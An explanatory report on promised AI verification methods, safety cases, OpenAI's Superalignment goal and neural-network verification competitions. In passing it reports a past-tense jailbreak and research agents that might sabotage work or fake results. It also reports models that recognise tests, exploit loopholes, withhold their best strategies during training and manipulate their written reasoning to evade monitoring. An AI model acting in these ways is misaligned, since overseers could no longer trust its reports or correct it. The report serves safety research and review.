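# Promised verification methods for AI: what was forecast, what arrived, and how far safety arguments should rely on them

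## What it means for a safety argument to rest on research not yet done

Verification methods for AI are techniques for showing that software that learns from data will behave safely, including in untested situations. For more than a decade, researchers, companies and government agencies have announced that methods would soon be ready for proving properties of the software mathematically, guaranteeing that it resists manipulated inputs, or reading its internal workings. A promise, in this report, is a public statement that a method will be ready by a given date or within a given period. Some arguments for the safety of AI systems already rely on promises, and the regulators, board members and outside reviewers who receive these arguments have to decide how much weight to give a method that does not yet exist.

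### Neural networks and the limits of testing

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Most of the learned systems that worry safety researchers are neural networks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network as layers of simple units, loosely similar to neurons in a brain, which pass numbers from one layer to the next. Each connection between units has a strength, or weight. When the network makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its output. In a network for images, the early layers may come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces, although nobody programmed them to.

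A programmer can open a conventional program and find the line that decides when a lift door closes. A neural network has no such line, because what it has learned is spread across many of its weights, which can number in the trillions. A developer can read every weight and still not know why an input led to a particular output. Developers are left with testing, which means giving the network inputs and checking its outputs.

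Testing can't cover every possible input, even for a network that reads small images. Researchers often try out new ideas on grey pictures of handwritten digits, 28 pixels by 28. Each of the 784 pixels can have any of 256 shades, so there are 256^784 possible pictures, or about 10^1888. A machine that had checked a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^27. *SINVAD* (2020), a paper on generating test images, points out that most of these pictures look like static. Testing only the plausible digits would require an exact description of which pictures are plausible, and nobody has one. Ignoring the static would also miss some errors, because a network can label a picture that resembles noise as a cheetah with high confidence.

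Engineers therefore choose a sample of inputs and measure how thorough it is, for example by the share of a network's units it activates. According to *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022), a test set can activate every unit and still miss faulty behaviour. Systems that accept ordinary language are even harder to test, because people can type anything. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got past a model's safety training just by putting harmful requests into the past tense. Bengio and colleagues also report that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes even a good test result weaker evidence.

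### Three families of method

The methods in question all aim at claims that a sample of tests cannot support.

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system meets a precisely stated property, called the specification, for every input in a stated set. *DeepGalaxy* (2022), for example, describes a verifier as checking whether a network satisfies a specification for all inputs. The method was meant to support claims such as that an autopilot never steers towards another aircraft. But a proof is only as good as its specification, and *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024), an engineering team's account of its own attempt, reports that the right set of inputs is hard to define for all but the simplest problems.

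Certified robustness is a narrower kind of proof. It shows that no alteration below a stated size changes a model's answer on a given input. It was meant to support the claim that an attacker cannot change an answer with an adversarial input, such as a picture or sound altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make the model err. As *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) notes, research on robustness is about whether a prediction stays the same near a chosen input, so a certified answer can still be wrong.

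Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. It was meant to support claims about why a system acts as it does, such as the claim that it is not deceiving its users or that it would behave the same way if nobody were watching. Specifications are hardest to write for these claims because nobody has defined honesty formally.

None of these methods yet provides much assurance about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026), writing with more than 100 contributors, conclude that proof techniques cannot currently give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. Some developers use interpretability to supplement their other checks, but Casper and Mindermann write that it remains unclear how much this adds to simpler methods.

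### Safety cases, and the step that is missing

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and they have since spread to aviation, defence and self-driving cars. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, divide a safety case into a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two.

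*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which the developer writes a safety case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker chooses whether to proceed. The developer has the burden of proof, because the system is presumed unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. The case has to be about outcomes, so a list of good practices the developer followed is not enough. Critics object that an adequate case is very hard to write and review, so a poor one can give false comfort. There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

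Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a driverless cart for warehouses. The cart's camera feeds images to a neural network, which tells the cart when to stop.

1. Claim: in this warehouse, at speeds up to two metres per second, the cart stops before it touches a person.
2. The cart comes to rest within one metre of receiving a stop signal. Evidence: 1,000 braking trials with a full load.
3. The network sends a stop signal whenever the camera shows a person within three metres. Evidence: 200,000 recorded pictures of people, with no misses.
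4. Small disturbances in the picture, such as sensor noise or a thin film of dust, do not cancel the signal. Evidence: none yet. The manufacturer expects a tool that can prove this within two years. **(Depends on a future method.)**
5. Argument: if steps 2, 3 and 4 hold, the cart always has room to stop, and the claim follows.

Finding no misses in 200,000 independent trials on recorded pictures supports a miss rate below roughly 1 in 67,000, at 95 per cent confidence, and only if people in the warehouse look like the people in the recordings. This evidence is limited, but a reviewer can inspect it today. For the step about dust and noise, the reviewer has only the manufacturer's expectation, and the conclusion does not follow without that step.

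A dependent argument is a safety argument with at least one step that needs a method or result that does not exist yet. In practice, such steps are seldom labeled. A plan to "monitor the model's internal states for signs of deception" reads as if the monitoring method already exists. A reader can identify dependent arguments by asking of each step whether the developer could hand over the evidence now.

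Some authors state openly where their safety arguments depend on future research. *Safety cases at AISI*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that anyone writing a safety case now for far more capable models must assume the results of future experiments or the availability of new methods. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) then outlined such a case in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. It concerns a hypothetical system that does AI research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by faking results. The developer trains the system through debates, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judge decides which is right, in the hope that honesty becomes the winning strategy.

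The safety case that Buhl and colleagues outline rests on four claims: the system has become good at the debate game; skill at the game implies that it is mostly honest; it will stay about as honest once in use; and the setting can tolerate some errors. The first claim needs evidence that the system did not hold back its best strategies during training to stop training from reinforcing them. Buhl and colleagues call this evidence an exploration guarantee. They write that nobody currently knows how to get one, and they strongly expect it to require new techniques for looking inside the model. They list several early ideas, one of which uses interpretability. Their argument therefore depends on certain research succeeding, and they say plainly that it is not yet strong.

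This kind of dependence is likely to become more common. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort safety arguments into four types and expect developers to move through them as systems grow more powerful. A developer can first argue inability (the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried), then control (outside restrictions would stop it), then trustworthiness (it could do great harm but reliably will not), and finally deference (humans rely on the word of trusted AI advisers). None of the sixteen example arguments they rated got full marks on all three criteria: whether a developer could make the argument soon, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would still apply to very powerful systems.

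Inability arguments, which claim that a model lacks the capability to cause serious harm, are the type developers have working techniques to support, but they are becoming harder to make. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. When developers cannot show inability, a safety argument needs other evidence. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes interpretability and provable verification among the possible foundations of future safety cases, and says that all of these approaches need substantial further research.

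### Three kinds of dependence

Whether it is reckless for a plan to rely on a method that doesn't exist yet depends largely on what happens to the system in the meantime. The cart manufacturer has three options for that period.

- **Conditional release.** The carts stay in the factory until the proof tool exists and the network passes.
- **Later detection.** The carts go to work now. When the tool arrives, the manufacturer will use it to find the pictures on which the network fails, and will then repair the network.
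- **Building ahead.** The manufacturer sells a light, slow cart that can at worst bruise a shin, while it designs a heavy, fast one around the same network. It expects to have the tool before the heavy cart ships.

Conditional release doesn't depend on a forecast of when the tool will arrive. If the tool comes ten years late, or never, the cart stays in the factory and can't hurt anyone. The manufacturer loses money and the warehouses lose a useful machine, but these losses belong in the business plan, not the safety case. A reviewer has to check only that the tool works once it arrives and that the manufacturer will really wait for it. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, came close to this position in November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic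 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

Unlike carts in a crate, an AI model can be put to use while it is withheld from the public. A company can run it internally, as with the research agent in the debate outline. The model is then already in use for the people and systems it can affect there, and holding back the public release does not supply the missing evidence. A firm that delays a model for more testing also risks losing customers to less cautious competitors, as Bengio and colleagues note.

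A plan to detect faults later needs a forecast of when the detection tool will arrive, because harm accumulates during the wait. Suppose the carts, without the proof, injure one person every five years on average. If the tool arrives after one year, the expected number of injuries before then is 0.2; if it arrives after ten, it is 2. Whether the plan is tolerable can therefore depend on a date that nobody knows. The calculation also assumes that a later repair can stop the harm. Where a single failure could be catastrophic and irreversible, finding the fault afterwards does not help the people it has already hurt.

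Building a system before the method for verifying it exists requires forecasting both when the method will be ready and when the system will become dangerous. The safety argument holds only if the method is ready first, so it can be no more likely to hold than the method is to arrive in time. If a developer gives the method an 80 per cent chance of arriving in time, the argument has a 20 per cent chance of failing, before counting any doubts about the rest of it.

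The manufacturer can close this gap by promising to keep the heavy cart in the factory if the tool is late. That turns building ahead into conditional release, and it is probably the most useful change a reviewer can ask for. It works only if somebody notices when D has come. This is easy with a cart, whose weight and speed can be measured, but much harder with a general-purpose model. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment, partly because models have begun to recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them.

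So two of the three plans depend on a date, and the date usually comes from people who are working on the method or who want to ship the product. They know the research best, but they also have reasons to be hopeful, and their plans can change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability researchers have moved away from their long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks and towards nearer-term safety work. Some promises are met early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal of having an automated way to find inputs that defeat the company's safeguards. The company set this goal with "moderate confidence" for January 2027 and met it in October 2026. A reviewer can't judge the next promise from one success or one change of plan, and needs to know how often such methods have arrived when promised.

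## How to score an old promise

Measuring how often methods arrived on time requires a fixed definition of arrival. Without one, a company's admirers and critics can read the same documents and reach opposite conclusions.

### What to write down

The scorer starts from the original statement and records its exact words, who made it and when, the date by which the method should be ready, and how confident the speaker was. The scorer then labels the statement a forecast, a goal or a commitment.

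A forecast is a claim about what will happen, a goal is something somebody is trying to achieve, and a commitment is a promise to do something, usually involving things the speaker controls, such as money, staff or a decision to wait. People who break a commitment have failed to do what they said they would, but people who miss a goal they described as ambitious have not misled anyone. This difference hardly matters to a safety argument that relied on the method, because the argument is missing a step either way. A count of how often promised methods arrive should therefore include missed goals as well as failed forecasts.

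Confidence matters for a similar reason. A researcher who gives a method a 30 per cent chance of arriving has not made a mistake if it doesn't arrive. The scorer can judge whether such percentages are accurate only over a run of forecasts. Most promises give confidence in words, like the "moderate confidence" in Anthropic's roadmap, and the scorer should copy the words rather than guess at a number.

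### Levels and verdicts

The scorer judges delivery at three levels because "it works" can mean very different things. An example is the tool the cart manufacturer expects, which would prove that dust and sensor noise cannot cancel a stop signal.

1. Small example: the tool proves the property for a toy network that reads handwritten digits.
2. Systems in real use: the tool runs on the network inside the carts that the manufacturer sells.
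3. Good enough to carry a safety claim: the proof covers as much dust and noise as a warehouse produces, and a competent reviewer accepts it as evidence for the missing step.

A tool might reach only the second level because it runs on the real network but proves only that the network resists disturbances much fainter than a film of dust.

At each level the promise gets one of six verdicts:

- On time: the method, as originally described, existed by the date.
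- Late: the date passed first, and the method either arrived afterwards or is still under development.
- Delivered in narrower form: something arrived that meets only part of the description, for example because it handles smaller networks or fewer properties.
- Goal changed: the promiser swapped the target for a different one. Anthropic's interpretability researchers did this in December 2026, when, as Lindsey explained, they turned from fully understanding networks to nearer-term safety work.
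- Abandoned: the promiser stopped trying.
- Not yet due: the date is still in the future.

### Where scoring goes wrong

Vague wording causes much of the difficulty in scoring an old promise. In 2025 OpenAI said it was aiming for an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2025). OpenAI declared the intern goal met in *Research acceleration* (2026), based on its own measurements. It defined an intern there as a system that does well-specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. But Fortune (2026) reported that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

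By OpenAI's definition the verdict is "on time", because human interns also need help. A reader who took "automated" to mean "without help" would score it "delivered in narrower form". When a promise has two reasonable readings, the scorer should write both down before looking at the outcome, then publish a verdict for each.

Goals also turn into forecasts as people repeat them. "Aiming to build" becomes "will have" in a headline, and then a safety plan cites the headline. This is one reason to keep the exact words, and another is that targets change. Suppose the cart manufacturer promises a proof against dust by 2027, but in 2027 it announces a proof against sensor noise instead. The new proof may be worth having, but the verdict on the old promise is "goal changed". Critics and journalists can also change a target by misquoting it.

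Memory also distorts the sample. A research team that breaks up amid resignations gets weeks of press coverage, while few people notice a tool that arrives three months early. Companies create the opposite bias, since they have reason to advertise the goals they met. Collecting promises by announcement date, before looking up their outcomes, avoids both biases. Otherwise the base rate, the share of comparable promises kept on time, mostly reflects which stories people remember.

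Sceptics have to follow the same rules. "This can never work" has no date, so a success can refute it but no number of failures can confirm it. The scorer should therefore ask the sceptic for a year and a level. Some sceptical claims have already failed, including the claim that no one could ever get AI to understand human values. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, leading researchers were still debating this in 2019, when many systems learned by trial and error in simulations, which offered no obvious way to teach values. Developers then began training language models on vast quantities of human writing, and the models now in use have picked up a good grasp of what people value.

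An AI can understand values without acting on them, and sceptics who doubt that people can control machines far more capable than themselves could still be right. Jan Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because current models "aren't really superhuman yet". The verdict on both the sceptics' doubt and the optimists' view is therefore "not yet due".

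### A worked example: OpenAI's Superalignment goal

Leike was also one of the two people behind the best-known promise in the field. On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist at the time. The team was meant to align superintelligence, that is, to get AI much smarter than humans to do what people intend. OpenAI admitted in the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), that it had no way to control such a system, because its existing techniques depended on human supervision and people cannot reliably supervise something much smarter than themselves.

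The announcement contains two promises of different types, so each gets its own entry.

| | Research goal | Compute pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Who and when | OpenAI, 5 July 2023 | OpenAI, 5 July 2023 |
| Exact words | "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years" | "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" |
| Date | July 2027 | July 2027 |
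| Stated confidence | "optimistic", but "not guaranteed to succeed" | None given |
| Type | Goal | Commitment |

Compute is computing power, in practice mostly time on specialised chips. A company can use all the compute it pledged and still discover nothing, so the three levels apply only to the research goal.

OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, and then run it on vast amounts of compute. Much of this goal was a promise of verification methods. To train the system, the company would use AI to help people judge work that is too hard to judge unaided. It would check the result with automated searches for bad behaviour and for problems in the model's internal workings. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether the checks caught them.

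A footnote also gives a test for success. Solving the problem would include producing evidence and arguments that convince machine learning and safety researchers that it is solved. Few promises come with a test, and this test puts the goal at the third level, good enough to support a safety claim.

#### The team

The team lasted ten months. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024 and that OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research efforts.

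Some observers thought the reorganization could help. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, described it as ending the researchers' isolation, but granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would put safety first. A company can keep a team's goal after dissolving the team, so OpenAI's decision to dissolve this one is not enough to judge the research.

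#### The compute

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn anonymously that it never received close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. One of the sources said nobody ever told the team how to count the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 to 2 per cent for three years with the bulk in the fourth. The first reading would give the team about four times as much compute as either of the others. Under the third, OpenAI could provide very little before July 2026 and still keep its promise.

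The pledge soon changed as people repeated it. OpenAI had promised 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by July 2023, which is a fixed amount. If its total compute has since grown tenfold, that amount is now 2 per cent of the total. In July 2024 a group of US senators asked about the pledge in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, but they described it as 20 per cent of OpenAI's "computing resources" and didn't mention 2023, which would make it a much larger promise.

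OpenAI's reply changed what the promised compute was for. NDTV (2024) reported that the company would keep its promise to spend the 20 per cent on safety-related research over multiple years. In the letter, OpenAI added that it had always meant safety work across the company, not just one team. The original wording partly supports this, since OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. But it offered the compute for superintelligence alignment and described its work on the safety of existing products as separate and additional. Counting all safety work towards the 20 per cent therefore makes the pledge easier to keep.

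The most natural reading of the promise is a fixed amount of compute, spent on superintelligence alignment by any team at OpenAI, by July 2027. Kahn's sources knew what one team received up to May 2024, which is strong evidence about that team but weak evidence about the whole company over four years. Determining whether OpenAI kept the promise would require its own records of how it used the compute. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, August 2026) does not help, because it reports the compute overhead of new safety monitoring and matches the 2023 number only by coincidence.

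#### The research since

In December 2023 the Superalignment team published a paper that Kahn describes as a successful attempt to have a weaker AI model control a stronger one. This is a small example of the supervision problem, with the weaker model in place of the human.

After the team broke up, OpenAI's main approach to checking alignment was chain-of-thought monitoring. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read that text for signs of bad intent. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself during training, so that models have no direct incentive to hide anything there. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the method became extremely important for studying the company's models, but that OpenAI can rely on it less and less. Models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning,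 and they can do more without writing any down. They also mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI often has to supervise.

Pachocki also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* describes a team that studies how to supervise increasingly intelligent systems and builds monitoring tools for Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that in November 2026 the company began letting four outside organisations evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's wider approach of combining alignment training with sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), blocking and monitoring. Using several layers makes sense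 when a developer cannot yet fully trust any one of them.

#### The verdicts

In September 2026, ten months before the goal was due, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki also thought it unlikely that researchers would soon have a satisfactory theory of how training carries over to new situations, at least without help from more powerful AI.

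OpenAI's published plans also no longer fit the July 2027 date for solving alignment. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher first and use it to solve the problem. It now aims to have an automated AI researcher, which it says could also work on alignment, by March 2028, eight months after the whole solution was due. A more specialised system could arrive sooner, or the solution could come by another route.

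| Promise | Level or reading | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research goal | Small example | On time |
| Research goal | Systems in real use | Delivered in narrower form: the methods work, imperfectly, on current models and not on superintelligence |
| Research goal | Good enough to carry a safety claim | Not yet due, and probably heading for "late" |
| Compute pledge | For the Superalignment team | Abandoned |
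| Compute pledge | For superintelligence alignment, by any team | Not yet due |
| Compute pledge | For safety research in general | Goal changed |

A sceptic who said in 2023 that OpenAI would miss its date also has to wait until July 2027 for a score. To earn "on time" at the third level, OpenAI would by then have to convince researchers outside the company, as its own footnote requires. The outside assessors could contribute evidence, but the models they can access now are not the superintelligent systems the goal was about.

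## Formal verification of neural networks

Formal verification is easier to assess than OpenAI's Superalignment goal, because researchers have tested the leading tools against one another every year since 2020. The problem is also precisely defined. Given a network f, a set X of inputs and a property P, a verifier must either prove that f(x) satisfies P for every x in X, or find a counterexample, an input in X whose output violates P. For the warehouse cart, X could be every picture that differs only slightly in brightness from one recorded picture of a person, and P could be that the network sends a stop signal.

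### Why the proofs are hard

Each unit in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total. A very common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) states that the rest of the network is a set of linear formulas, which standard software handles easily.

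For a single input, a simple calculation shows whether a unit's total is positive. Across a set of inputs, the total may be positive for some and negative for others, so a proof has to cover both cases. Two such units give up to four combinations of cases, and n units give up to 2^n. For 300 units, that is up to about 2 × 10^90, far too many to check one by one.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a network has a counterexample, an input that violates the property being verified, is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a method that could always find one quickly would also quickly solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. One is 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that researchers can translate into a network that has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution. This result concerns the worst case. Many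 practical problems are easier, and verifiers take advantage of this.

### Proving a property of two units

Most current verifiers calculate limits on what a network can output. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the main techniques, and a small network adapted from one of its examples shows how the techniques differ.

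The network has two inputs, a and b, each between −1 and 1. One unit computes p = ReLU(a + b) and the other computes q = ReLU(a − b). The output is y = p + q. The task is to prove that y never exceeds 2.5.

**Interval bounds** follow the range of each number through the network. The sum a + b lies between −2 and 2, so p lies between 0 and 2. q has the same range, so y lies between 0 and 4, which doesn't prove the property. But y can't reach 4, because a + b and a − b would both have to be 2, and b would then have to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The bound is too loose because the method treats p and q as unrelated, and in deeper networks this error grows from layer to layer.

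**Linear bounds** keep track of how p and q depend on the inputs. For any z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is at most z/2 + 1, so p is at most (a + b)/2 + 1 and q is at most (a − b)/2 + 1. Adding these cancels b and shows that y is at most a + 2, which is never more than 3. This bound is tighter than 4 but still not tight enough.

**Branch and bound** splits the problem into cases and calculates new bounds for each.

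1. If a + b is negative, p is 0. Then y equals q, which is at most 2, so this case needs no further work.
2. If a + b is zero or more, p equals a + b. The linear bound on q still allows y to reach 3, so the verifier splits again.
   - If a − b is negative, q is 0 and y equals a + b, which is at most 2.
   - Otherwise y equals (a + b) + (a − b), or 2a, which is also at most 2.

The output therefore never exceeds 2, which proves the property. The verifier needed three final cases instead of four because it closed the first case without splitting the second unit. In a large network, closing a case early can remove the need to check an enormous number of others. If the task had been to prove that y never exceeds 1.5, the search would have found a counterexample such as a = 1 and b = 0, where y is 2.

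Interval and linear bounds are sound, meaning they never prove anything false, but they sometimes return "unknown". Branch and bound gives a definite answer if it has enough time, but in the worst case the time it needs grows exponentially with the number of units.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Before 2017, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with 10 to 20 units in a single hidden layer. Katz and colleagues built a verifier called Reluplex that could handle 300 units. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. Reluplex starts from trial values that may violate some of the ReLU rules, then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Once it had split about a tenth of the units, the rest often needed no splitting.

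Katz and colleagues tested their method on networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had stored its advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, a size that raised concerns for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, the developers trained 45 networks totaling less than three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speed of each, and scores five possible instructions: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

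Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. The table gives their results for six of them.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41; ran out of time on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours in total |
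| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | Not given |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

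The counterexample confirmed a fault that simulations had shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour turned out to be acceptable, so the fault was in the specification.

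There is no sign that these networks ever flew in certified form. Katz and colleagues call them an early prototype, and the main development work was still on the lookup table. The proofs covered only the networks' advice. Katz and colleagues left it to later work to show that an aircraft following that advice would avoid a collision.

The networks have since become a standard test for new verifiers, and progress on them has been fast. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems in a set built from the same ten properties, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. Each problem had a limit of 116 seconds, and the best tools solved many in about two seconds. Part of the gain comes from better hardware.

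### The annual competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) began in 2020. The organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. Teams choose their settings before the final test problems become public, according to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024). Interest grew early, and *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) counted twelve teams. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that the networks and specifications became larger and more complex each year from 2020 to 2022.

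*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. In the main track, thirteen tools competed on up to 3,373 problems involving 467 networks for tasks such as recognising images, detecting malware and managing power grids. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, solved 3,164 problems (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

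| Benchmark | Parameters in largest network | Solved by the winner | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 | 139 | 38 |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 1.7 million | 36 of 45 | 0 | 36 |
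| Vision transformers | 76,000 | 123 of 200 | 123 | 0 |

A tool can solve most of a benchmark without proving that a network is safe. This happened on the competition's traffic-sign benchmark, where no tool proved any of the properties.

The 94 per cent is also not an estimate of how often verification would work on a product. The participants vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, and almost a third of the problems concern the tiny sentence classifiers. Some proposers simplified their networks first. The object-detection benchmark, for example, uses a well-known model with its main part replaced by a much smaller network. The properties can also be narrow. In one benchmark, the property is that a robot's vision system still recognises an object after the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

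Vibecheck, the runner-up, may matter for forecasts because its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It solved 3,108 problems without a recorded error. It mostly combines known techniques, so it is better evidence that AI can speed up building verifiers than that AI can overcome the methods' limits.

#### Wrong answers

A proof is useful in a safety case only if the verifier is correct. In 2026, eight of the thirteen tools gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. Agate, an early prototype, did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug in how it reported counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such errors, and the winner had one. The published totals do not separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples, although a false proof is much more dangerous for a safety case.

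The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no other tool finds the counterexample. This makes it hard to trust a 2026 result in which a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, when no other tool managed more than 123. The designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples from that benchmark, and Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not expose faulty verifiers. ACT also made ten errors on other benchmarks.

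Rounding is another source of error, because computers store most numbers only approximately. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that rounding prevented Reluplex from guaranteeing sound results. Until 2026, the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a small margin, so two contradictory answers to the same problem could both count as correct. The organisers have tightened this rule and eventually want tools to produce proofs that other software can check. A reviewer of a safety case could ask for such proofs now.

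### Larger networks and transformers

The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGG-16, an image classifier that entered in 2022. A language model with a trillion weights would be about 7,000 times as large as VGG-16 and about 13 million times as large as the biggest model in the vision-transformer benchmark.

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on how many of its inputs can vary as well as on its size. One benchmark contains image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers vary, and the winner solved 20 of its 21 problems. A language model may have to handle thousands of words, each of which could vary.

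Memory is a more immediate limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin say that standard verifiers have to fit a network's weights and the data for its bounds on one graphics processor. They tried two ways of splitting the work between two processors. One nearly halved peak memory use, but on a deeper network its output bounds were off by more than 700. The other kept the bounds identical and cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent. Savings of this size help with somewhat larger networks, but they don't close a gap of several thousand times.

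Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose attention mechanism also makes them harder to verify. Attention determines how much each word affects the processing of the others. It multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and straight lines or flat planes fit such products badly. For example, if s and t both lie between −1 and 1, the plane s − t + 1 is a valid upper bound on the product st. It is exact at s = −1 and t = 1, but at s = 1 and t = −1 it gives 3 when the true product is −1. The plane t − s + 1 is also a valid upper bound, but it is exact at the second point and gives 3 at the first.

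Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two planes by using a ReLU to express whichever is lower. They then apply existing techniques for bounding ReLUs. On 1,400 problems with ten models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, this gave tighter bounds in most cases. Liu and colleagues still describe transformer verification as "at a very early stage".

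Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent attempt in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. They verified outputs of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, and believe nobody had reported this at that size before. They considered only tiny changes to the numbers that represent each word. By their calibration, a typical change covered 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest different word or word fragment, so the result doesn't cover what happens when a user changes even one word.

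The guarantee is also weaker than a strict proof. Zhang and colleagues have a formula for a safe limit on the method's error, but for results across the whole model they use a tighter estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor. They searched for counterexamples in 450 combinations of text and change size and found none. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41 per cent of cases, although judging by the search, up to 91 per cent might be certifiable. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

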